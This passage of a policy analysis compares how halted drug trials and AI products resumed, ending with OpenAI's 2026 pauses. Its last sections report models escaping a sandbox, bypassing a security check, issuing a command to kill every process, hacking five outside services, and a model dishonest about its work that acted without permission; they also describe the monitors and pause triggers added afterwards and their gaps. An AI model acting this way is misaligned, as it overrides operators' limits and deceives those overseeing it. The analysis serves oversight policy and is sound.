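When the FDA lifted the holds, Intellia did not know why a few patients had reacted so badly. In August 2026 the company reported a genetic analysis of more than 600 patient samples (Intellia Therapeutics, 2026). The highest transaminase levels had all occurred in people with one version of an HLA gene. HLA genes make proteins that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign material, so the result suggests that an immune reaction causes the injury.

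Leonard told investors that the five highest rises were all in carriers, but that most carriers had no worrying rise. He thought the benefits could still outweigh the risks for carriers. Intellia has begun giving test results for enrolled patients and those being screened to the doctors running the trials, but it has not announced that it will exclude carriers.

Excluding carriers would turn away many people to protect a few. Still, five out of five is a striking pattern that would justify at least monitoring carriers more closely than other patients. The discovery came from studying blood samples rather than from enrolling cautiously, which suggests that a sponsor should keep looking for the cause of a halt after it has permission to resume.

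Intellia finished enrolling MAGNITUDE-2 in the third quarter of 2026, with more than 60 patients, and was still enrolling MAGNITUDE in November, according to Intellia Therapeutics (2026).

### Dose ceilings and partial holds

The FDA can also leave part of a trial running, or let a trial resume with a limit on the dose. In June 2024 it placed a partial hold on a trial of a cancer drug from BioNTech and its Chinese partner MediLink because of the risk to patients at higher doses. When it lifted the hold in August, the companies said they would go no higher than 3 milligrams per kilogram. This limit resembles the 70 percent power limit at San Onofre, but it had better evidence behind it, because patients had already taken the lower doses and the companies could compare their side effects with those at higher doses.

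MacroGenics, a US biotechnology company, had a different kind of partial hold in December 2018, after liver side effects in a trial of another cancer drug. It could not enrol new patients, but people already in the trial could keep receiving the drug. Stopping treatment can itself harm someone with advanced cancer, and patients who have tolerated several doses face less uncertainty than new ones. The same arrangement would have made little difference at Rocket or Intellia, where each patient receives a single infusion.

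A partial hold can also apply to only one group of patients. In 2017 the FDA let Solid Biosciences go ahead with the lower dose of a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, but not with the higher dose until the company had supplied more information. Under an ordinary dose-raising plan, a sponsor moves up once patients at the lower dose have done well enough. Solid also needed the FDA to lift the partial hold before it could begin the higher dose.

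## Two trials that resumed and were halted again

Intellia resumed treating patients without knowing why some had liver reactions, so it relied mainly on closer monitoring. Two earlier trials resumed with a definite explanation for their patient deaths and based their new conditions on it. In both, another patient died within nine months. The new conditions depended on explanations that were wrong or incomplete.

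### Why Juno blamed fludarabine

JCAR015, from the Seattle company Juno Therapeutics, was a CAR-T therapy for adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, had returned or resisted treatment. A laboratory alters a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, to attack the cancer, and doctors infuse them back. The cells then multiply in the body, so the dose only partly determines how many the patient ends up with.

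The FDA had halted an earlier trial of JCAR015 in 2014, after two patients died of a runaway inflammatory reaction. The Hospitalist reported that the trial resumed with changes to enrolment and dosing. In the next trial, ROCKET, patients first had chemotherapy with cyclophosphamide to prepare the body for the new cells. The trial plan was to add a second drug, fludarabine, after a set number of patients, and Juno added it in the spring of 2016. Juno's other cell therapies had worked better with both drugs, and ten patients who had received both in the earlier trial had shown no sign of extra risk.

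In May a patient died of brain swelling. Juno, the FDA and the trial's safety board thought that other factors might explain the death, and the trial continued unchanged. Then two more patients died of brain swelling within a week. Juno paused the trial after the first of these two deaths, and the FDA imposed a hold on 6 July.

Juno set out its case against fludarabine to investors the next day, according to Juno Therapeutics' *Revised Remarks from July 7, 2016 Conference Call* (2016). ROCKET had treated just over 20 patients, about a third of them with fludarabine, and all three patients who died were in that group. If seven of 21 patients received the drug, all three deaths would fall among them by chance only about once in 38 times. The biology also fitted this explanation, since with fludarabine the new cells multiplied earlier and faster, and fever came within a day or two instead of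 nearly a week. Hans Bishop, the chief executive, said the drug acted like a "dose amplifier".

But fludarabine could not be the whole explanation. Juno had given its other two cell therapies to 90 patients after both drugs without a similar run of deaths, although one patient on a higher cell dose had died of brain swelling. Juno's finance chief said the problem was the chemotherapy combined with JCAR015 at that dose. All three patients who died were under 25. Juno checked its manufacturing records and found nothing linked to the deaths.

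Juno called fludarabine "the most likely and the most appropriately modifiable factor". The fact that a factor is easy to change is a good reason to change it first, but not evidence that it caused the deaths.

### Six days on hold

The FDA asked for revised versions of the consent form, the protocol and the brochure for the trial's doctors, along with a copy of Juno's slides. Juno would drop fludarabine, keep the cell dose and treat 50 patients with cyclophosphamide alone. The agency lifted the hold on 12 July, as BioCentury's *Juno rebounds after FDA lifts hold* (2016) reported.

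In November two more patients developed brain swelling in the same week, and Juno itself stopped the trial. Both patients died, according to *Juno Therapeutics puts ALL trial on hold after additional deaths* (Fitzhugh, 2016). Juno abandoned JCAR015 in March 2017 (Healio, 2017).

The November deaths showed only that patients could die without fludarabine. A review, *Clinical development of CAR T cells*, went too far in concluding that they ruled out the chemotherapy as the cause. *Biomarkers of cytokine release syndrome and neurotoxicity related to CAR-T cell therapy* describes a later analysis by Mark Gilbert, who had been Juno's chief medical officer during the hold. He traced the swelling mainly to early, rapid growth of the cells and to high levels of IL-15, a signalling protein that makes T cells multiply. The two drugs together raise IL-15 before the infusion. On this account, fludarabine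 added to a danger that already existed. *The Advent of CAR T-Cell Therapy for Lymphoproliferative Neoplasms* describes the precise cause as unknown.

Juno's next product, JCAR017, used a fixed mix of two types of T cell and a different internal signal to make them grow. According to *Current status and perspective of CAR-T and CAR-NK cell therapy trials*, it had a better safety record than JCAR015. That suggests JCAR015's design was part of the problem, though Juno changed too many features at once to show which one mattered. Fludarabine remains useful. *Has the shortage of fludarabine altered the current paradigm of lymphodepletion* reports that adding it to cyclophosphamide helps the cells last longer and improves survival.

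### What would have protected Juno's patients

Juno kept the old cell dose because about 14 patients had received it with cyclophosphamide alone and none had died from the treatment. A lower dose would have been a safeguard in case Juno was wrong about fludarabine. The company said it would need much lower doses if it ever used fludarabine with JCAR015 again, because it suspected that patients' overall exposure to the cells was too high.

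That was weak evidence. ROCKET enrolled 38 people, so about 31 of them probably had cyclophosphamide alone, and two of those died of brain swelling. At that rate, there would be no such deaths among the first 14 patients about two times in five.

The trial also had no dwell time between patients. The first three deaths came about a week after infusion, so with a two-week gap doctors would probably have seen the first July case before treating the next patient, and the same may be true of November. The trial would have been much slower, since treating 50 patients two weeks apart would take nearly two years. Spacing out only the first three patients, as Rocket later did, would probably not have helped, because the November deaths came four months after the restart.

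The May death should have stopped the trial automatically. Juno knew of only four cases of brain swelling among the 129 leukaemia patients in its trials, three of them in ROCKET. A rule that any death from brain swelling stops the trial would have halted ROCKET before the two deaths that led to the hold. Instead, people with reasons to continue judged the death after it happened and found an explanation that let the trial go on.

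### AT132 and the boys' livers

X-linked myotubular myopathy is an inherited disease that leaves boys too weak to breathe without help and kills about half of them within 18 months, according to BioPharma Dive. Audentes Therapeutics, which the Japanese company Astellas bought in early 2020, developed a gene therapy for it called AT132. Like Rocket's therapy, AT132 is a single infusion of a gene-carrying virus.

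*Safety and efficacy of gene replacement therapy for X-linked myotubular myopathy (ASPIRO)* (Shieh, Kuntz and colleagues, 2023) reports that six boys received 1.3 × 10¹⁴ copies of the gene per kilogram of body weight, and 17 then received 3.5 × 10¹⁴. At each dose, doctors treated one boy first and collected at least four weeks of his results before treating others, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *ASPIRO* (2024).

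A boy at the higher dose died in the spring of 2020, and the FDA halted the trial on 7 May. Two more boys, who had received their infusions before the halt, died in June and August. All three had severe cholestasis, in which bile backs up in the liver. The first sign, one to four weeks after the infusion, was a rise in bilirubin, the waste product that had also risen in Intellia's patient. The form of bilirubin that the liver has already processed eventually reached at least 34 times the normal limit. The boys' livers then failed, and steroids and other drugs that suppress the immune system did not help.

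In August 2020, when two of the boys had died and the third was severely ill, the investigators Shieh, Bönnemann and colleagues described what the three had in common in a letter, *Re* (2020). They were older and heavier than most, so they had received some of the largest total amounts of virus. All three had also shown signs of cholestasis before treatment. None of the younger, lighter boys at the higher dose had the same reaction, nor did any of the six at the lower dose. Healthy monkeys had tolerated more than twice the higher dose.

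The FDA lifted the hold on 23 December 2020 but allowed only the lower dose, a 63 percent cut. It also required closer liver monitoring and the use of drugs that help children with other forms of cholestasis. The lower dose was still almost twice the one that Rocket later judged too high for its own product, though the two treatments may not be directly comparable.

### The only boy treated after the restart

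The next boy was two and a half years old and weighed 14.7 kilograms. He received about a third as much virus as the lightest of the three who had died. After his liver tests became abnormal, Astellas (2021) announced on 1 September that it had stopped dosing, and the FDA imposed a second hold two days later. He died on 9 September. According to Astellas (2021), he was the only participant treated since the restart.

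He was younger and lighter than the others and had received much less virus, but he also had a history of cholestasis. The entry criteria, as Shieh and colleagues explain, set limits on two liver enzymes and excluded boys with blood-filled cavities in the liver, a known danger of the disease. The criteria did not exclude boys with past cholestasis, and all four boys who died had met them.

Evidence has since grown that the disease itself harms the liver. Of 34 untreated boys whom doctors followed before the trial, 12 had at least one episode of raised bilirubin. In zebrafish, losing the gene causes severe cholestasis, according to *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*. In 2022 a company stopped testing a different kind of drug, which used no virus, in patients with related muscle diseases because their liver enzymes rose. AT132 probably made an existing liver weakness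 much worse. The dose may still have mattered, but even the lower dose was too high for a boy with that weakness.

The low-dose group had also shown a warning sign before the first halt. About six weeks after his infusion, one of the original six boys had an episode of cholestasis in which one liver enzyme reached 87 times the normal limit. He recovered, which may be why the investigators did not count his case as similar to the fatal ones. The survival of all six boys was weak evidence that the lower dose was safe. If it had been as deadly as the higher dose, which killed three of 17 boys, there would still have been about a 30% chance that all six survived.

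The restart lacked a rule excluding boys with liver problems. The investigators already knew that the first three boys to fall severely ill had probably all had cholestasis beforehand, but the restart relied on monitoring and medicine to manage it. Excluding every boy with a history of liver trouble would have protected the fourth, but it would also have turned away more than half of the trial's participants, most of whom came to no serious harm. A narrower rule could have excluded only boys with signs of cholestasis until researchers understood the risk.

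Astellas's trigger for halting worked better than Juno's. Astellas stopped the trial after one boy had abnormal test results, before he died and before dosing anyone else. The halt could not help him because he had already received the infusion.

### The case for resuming anyway

Both restarts exposed fewer people to the danger than continuing unchanged would have. At Juno, three of about seven patients given fludarabine died of brain swelling, compared with two of perhaps 17 who joined after the company dropped the drug. Removing it probably saved lives, even though fludarabine was not the only cause of the swelling.

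The patients also had few good treatments left. In the first JCAR015 trial, 82 percent had a complete remission and between 35 and 40 percent seemed likely to survive for years, much better than with further chemotherapy. But instead of ROCKET, some patients could have joined another Juno trial, which was testing a similar cell therapy with a better record in adults with the same leukaemia. All 22 adults in the results Juno gave investors in July 2016 had gone into remission, though that trial can't have had room for everyone.

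The families of boys with myotubular myopathy had no such alternative. The trial report gives these results up to February 2022:

| Group | Boys | Deaths | Came off the ventilator | Walking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower dose | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Higher dose | 17 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Untreated | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The groups were small and the investigators did not assign boys to them purely at random, so the death rates are hard to compare. Boys on the lower dose also had more time to improve. But treated boys seem to have died about as often as untreated ones, and most of the treated boys who survived could breathe on their own. A parent who knew all this could reasonably have chosen the infusion. Resuming at the lower dose was defensible, but doing so without a rule about cholestasis is harder to defend.

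In late 2023 the 20 remaining boys were all still alive, according to BioPharma Dive, but the second hold was still in place. By then Astellas had licensed a different gene therapy for the disease, one that nobody had yet tested in patients.

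## ChatGPT in Italy, Cruise robotaxis and Grok after halts by public authorities

The FDA has been halting drug trials for decades, but no regulator had comparable powers over AI products when problems arose with ChatGPT, Cruise's driverless taxis and Grok. A privacy authority halted ChatGPT, a state motor vehicle department halted Cruise's taxis, and several communications regulators halted Grok. Each used laws it already enforced, and those laws shaped the conditions for the product's return.

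### What Italy demanded of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation that soon went beyond the bug. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. He objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and nothing kept children from signing up. OpenAI then closed the service to Italian users.

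OpenAI met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), a second order, required OpenAI to take nine measures. The ban would lapse once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, and the last two had later deadlines. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes how OpenAI responded to each measure.

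| Measure | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the return** | | |
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | Published it in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let people in Italy object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Online form |
| 3. Let them correct false data or, if that is impossible, delete it | 30 April | Deletion through the same form; still studying correction |
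| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and a pop-up |
| 5. Stop relying on the user contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" |
| 6. Let users opt out of training on their own conversations | 30 April | Opt-out form |
| 7. Ask everyone's age at first login | 30 April | Age gate based on what users declare |
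| **After the return** | | |
| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages, then start using it | 31 May, then 30 September | Sent options on 31 May; chose a contractor on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without agreeing them |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, the day OpenAI wrote to say it had finished the first seven measures. ANSA (2023) reported the Garante's account of the improvements. The order did not require the Garante to decide separately whether the service could resume, so it had little time to check OpenAI's claims, though anyone could have checked most of them in a browser.

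Two of OpenAI's measures were looser than the order's wording. OpenAI could not reliably correct false statements, so it offered deletion, which the order allowed as a fallback. The order's Italian text also required an age gate that kept out minors, but OpenAI's gate turned away only those who gave an age under 13. Teenagers could enter if they said a parent had agreed. The Garante accepted this, and later counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

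ChatGPT's return in Italy was conditional but not staged. The service had about 1.8 million monthly users there in March 2023, and all of them could return at once. There was no obvious reason to readmit them gradually, since a privacy notice is either in place or not. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that the investigation would continue within a task force of European data-protection authorities.

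### The deadlines after the return

OpenAI missed the first of the later deadlines. On 15 May the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* carried OpenAI advertisements about ChatGPT, and *La Repubblica* also ran an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI also put up a web page and proposed making a video with the Garante, but it had not cleared any of this with the Garante first. Three days later the Garante objected strongly and asked for a new plan. OpenAI offered messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante judged the newspaper and television plans below its expectations and unlikely to reach the intended public.

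The campaign mattered because it was for people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had probably trained its models on information about them from the web, but they would not see a pop-up at login and could object only if someone told them.

OpenAI did better on age verification. In May it listed possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and the Garante told it to choose. The day before the September deadline, OpenAI reported that it had hired Yoti, a British company, to check ages. After a short trial it settled on three methods: software that estimates the user's age from a selfie, a scan of an identity document, or a small credit card authorisation. Yoti tells OpenAI only the result. Yoti put the average error of its selfie estimates at 1.79 years, which is large for distinguishing a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

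The 11 April order reserved the Garante's right to step in again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the measures badly, but it did not specify what failures would trigger this. When the campaign failed, the Garante left ChatGPT running and pursued the company for a fine. That was probably proportionate, since cutting off 1.8 million people over a publicity campaign would have been hard to defend. But enforcement of the last condition of ChatGPT's return then depended on a fine that took nearly 18 months to impose.

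### The fine and the court

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported on 20 December 2024. Of this, €9 million was for the lack of a legal basis, poor information and missing age checks before the halt, €320,000 was for failing to report the March bug to the Garante, and the remaining €5.68 million was for the failed campaign. OpenAI had argued that it had little more than a month, a small staff and no experience of such campaigns, and that at worst it had misread the order. The Garante rejected these arguments because it had made the campaign a condition of the service's return. It also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign for six months.

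A year and a half after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante wrote that the problem of the chatbot's false statements about people, one of the original reasons for the halt, was far from solved. It passed that part of the case to the Irish authority.

OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine, provided that the company gave a bank or insurance guarantee for the whole sum. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a main office in the EU deals with one lead authority, in the country where that office is located. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case against the company and nine months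 before it issued the fine.

The Garante had argued that the violations it punished were over by then, and that only cases about continuing violations had to move to Ireland. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings the national authorities together, which says that a change of office "mainly" concerns continuing violations. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that under the same opinion what matters is whether the authority has reached a final decision. If jurisdiction depended on the kind of violation, a court would have to examine the violations before it could decide which authority could punish them.

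The judge did not rule on OpenAI's other nine arguments, including the one about the campaign, so no court has decided whether the company broke the conditions of its return. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, said that the judge had overturned the substance of the decision, but the full reasons contradict this. When the ruling came out, the Garante could still appeal. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a later analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reading of the rules unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement against companies that launch first and set up in the EU afterwards.

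Within 17 days, OpenAI met, at least on paper, all seven measures required before ChatGPT could return to Italy. It then failed to meet a measure that fell due after the return, and the authority that set it lost the power to punish the failure. In any conditional return, it is safer to require that important conditions be met beforehand.

### California's ladder of permits

California already authorized driverless cars in stages before it halted Cruise's robotaxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (commercial use). To carry passengers, a company also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission. Each permit can limit the streets, hours, speeds and weather in which the cars operate.

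Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had moved through these permit stages over several years. It got its permit for driverless testing in 2020 and its deployment permit in 2021, which at first limited it to San Francisco at night and to 30 miles an hour. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission let it charge fares across the city at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

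On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible.

The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. According to KQED, the DMV acted over safety and because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. Motor Authority reported that the DMV had told Cruise what it must do to get the permits back, though the DMV does not seem to have published those steps. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the whole video. It later hired lawyers, who found that its staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection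 and had not told the officials about the dragging.

Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) noted that Cruise could still drive with a human at the wheel. The halt was therefore partial and moved the company down to the lowest level of permission. A regulator with graded levels of permission can respond in proportion without devising new measures, but the Garante had no such levels.

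### How far Cruise got

Cruise then went further than California required. Within days it suspended driverless cars in every city, and in November it took its supervised and manually driven cars off public roads too. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff.

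Cruise returned to the streets of Phoenix in April 2024, with people driving the cars to map the city. In May it let the software drive there again with a safety driver ready to take over, and it then did the same in Dallas and Houston. In September it returned to California, in Sunnyvale and Mountain View, well outside San Francisco. It planned to start there with manual driving and move on to supervised testing with at most five cars. Cruise chose these steps itself, and its existing California permit covered the ones in that state.

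On 10 December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited strong competition and the time and money needed to grow the business. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, had kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout. Cruise had not put a car back on public roads without a human at the wheel, and California never restored its driverless permits.

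The staged return provided little evidence that Cruise had fixed the fault that led to the halt. Supervised driving let Cruise count how often its drivers had to intervene, but the fault had appeared only after an unusual collision, and a safety driver would probably have stopped the car before it dragged anyone. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A few cars with drivers could not cover that distance in a reasonable time, so the evidence for the repair had to come from simulation and from staged crashes on closed tracks.

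The DMV had also complained about Cruise's lack of candour, which driving could not test. Federal authorities dealt with this separately. In September 2024 the US road safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and required it to report regularly on its driving and software changes. In November Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed with prosecutors to pay $500,000 and set up a compliance programme. If the business had lasted, these conditions might have been a fair test of whether Cruise had changed.

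Cruise's case also shows that a careful return can fail commercially. Each step cost money and earned none, and the owner gave up before the later steps, so it is unknown whether Cruise would have passed them.

### Grok's return on promises

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. At the end of 2025 users began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results in public. Some images showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI formal notices, and complained that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report bad images.

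People could still get around the blocks by using Grok through X or with software that hides a user's location, but the blocks added to the pressure on X. The company first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within about three weeks of the first block. The Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove the image-editing function that had led to the block. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, saying that X had added safeguards and that it would keep monitoring. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it was taking. Indonesia's communications ministry called the return conditional and said it would keep checking and would block Grok again if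 it found further violations.

Indonesia therefore had something close to a preset trigger for a new block, which the Garante had lacked, but it did not say how many violations would set it off or how it would look for them. None of the three governments seems to have published a test of Grok from before its return. Reuters reporters tested Grok in the second half of January, after X had announced its new measures, and it still produced sexualised images of real people in most of their attempts, even when they said that the person had not consented. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so Grok may have been stricter in South-East Asia, but the result counts against accepting a letter as grounds for restoring access.

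An official with an ordinary account could have run a better check by sending Grok a few hundred requests, using photographs of volunteers, and counting the refusals. The authorities could have used that count as the criterion for lifting the block, then repeated the requests a month later to see whether the safeguards had lasted. Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations in January instead of blocking Grok.

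### Why two of these halts are weak precedents

Italy halted ChatGPT because of how OpenAI used personal data, and the three Asian countries halted Grok because of the pictures it made for its users. Nobody in either case feared that the model would act outside its operator's control, so their returns to service are limited evidence about a halted model that has done so.

In both cases the authorities could specify the harm they wanted to stop, and a person visiting the website or typing requests could see whether it had stopped. More users meant more of the same harm, not a new kind, so there was little to learn from restoring access in stages. An AI agent that breaks into computers without permission is much harder to clear for renewed use. It may behave well in a test because the test differs from real work, or because it can tell that it is being tested. Wider permissions can also bring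 out behaviour that did not appear under narrow ones.

National blocks also leave the model running. They cut off some users of ChatGPT and Grok, but both kept working in other countries. Such a block can protect Italians from misuse of their data fairly well. It would do much less against an agent that attacks computers over the internet, since the agent can attack a country's computers from outside it.

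Of the three, Cruise comes closest to that problem, because its car did something dangerous that its makers had not foreseen, in a situation too rare to reproduce in ordinary driving. The AI agents whose behavior led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work in 2026 posed a similar problem, but neither company had a public series of staged permits to rely on.

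## How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted paused work in 2026

Three times in 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a model had gone beyond the limits its operators set, and later resumed it. No public authority ordered these pauses or had to approve the restarts. OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting, judged whether it had met them and decided how much to publish. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also paused some of its work that summer. In June, though, the US government had forced it to withdraw two models and decided when they could come back.

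### A long-running model goes back into limited use

OpenAI's first pause involved a model built to work alone on one problem for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting its own staff use it in a limited, monitored way. On 20 July, OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) what had gone wrong.

In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already copied the method into their own entries in a public contest. In another case, the model worked around a security check and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so.

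OpenAI then cut off access. Its safety controls had mostly checked one action at a time, but a long-running model can take many steps that each look harmless and together do something nobody would have approved. The company wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

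Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The comparison is rough, because the model does not behave the same way every time and OpenAI could not rebuild the original conditions exactly.

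The severity ratings are also debatable. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might not have rated that minor. The replay also covered failures OpenAI already knew about, whereas the trouble had come from behaviour its tests had not anticipated.

OpenAI did not name the person or group that approved the model's return. Access stayed limited and monitored, but the company did not say how long this stage would last at minimum or what results would allow wider use. When the monitor pauses a session, the user can review what happened and let the model continue. By 20 July, several weeks after the return, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was already adjusting them to interrupt less often. That may be sensible, since the first version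 was deliberately cautious, but when the operator at Three Mile Island changed a limit, an inspector checked the analysis.

### Two weeks without training, and a longer wait for the largest run

In July OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the environment to contain them.

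OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each paused job to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success, so a model that finds a way to cheat may learn to cheat more.

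OpenAI set out its conditions for restarting work on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It also added network controls meant to stop any single compromised job or service from opening a route to the internet. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Until then OpenAI had monitored only the uses it considered riskiest. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

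The monitoring can also lead OpenAI to pause work again. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

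This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which Juno's trial did not do after its first death from brain swelling. The weakness is that up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, and the long-running model had needed only an hour to get out of its sandbox.

OpenAI resumed work in stages. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. It restarted the large run on 28 August and announced the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

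OpenAI said there that it had restarted the run once the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say what the smaller runs had shown. It published good test results for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, but did not say whether its decision to restart had depended on them. The public therefore does not know whether the smaller runs could have led OpenAI to wait longer.

OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 18 August many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the stricter standard, starting with safety research. This was the summer's clearest criterion for ending a pause, because engineers could check whether a job was running in an approved environment. But OpenAI was also rewriting its main rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios'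 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra's release in stages

OpenAI slowed development of Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, because it concluded on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

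On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release under the framework. It released the model two days later, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

OpenAI says Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before the company allowed wider internal use. One test, which drew on the Hugging Face attack, measured whether models given extremely hard tasks would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent for Sol on what seems to be the same or a very similar test, without explaining the difference.

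OpenAI then released Astra's abilities in stages. Ordinary users got a model that refuses most advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers could use it for such work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to others doing defensive work through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

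OpenAI also monitors Astra after release and can stop a task if the model seems to be acting without authorisation. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops. OpenAI expects to loosen these checks and expand access, but it has not said what evidence would justify the next step or how long it will wait.

Limiting the most dangerous skill to fewer people reduces exposure more effectively than limiting the total number of users, since a few skilled attackers could do most of the damage. The test results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI itself, which modelled the test on a failure it had already seen and had trained Astra specifically to stay within its authorised scope. A model can learn to avoid one kind of trap and still misbehave in a situation that looks different.

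The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse, and OpenAI scrapped its planned release at the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training.

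This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Commercial reasons may therefore also have favored the decision. The episode also shows that one version's clean results are weak evidence about the next version, which came less than a month later.

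### Training without the internet

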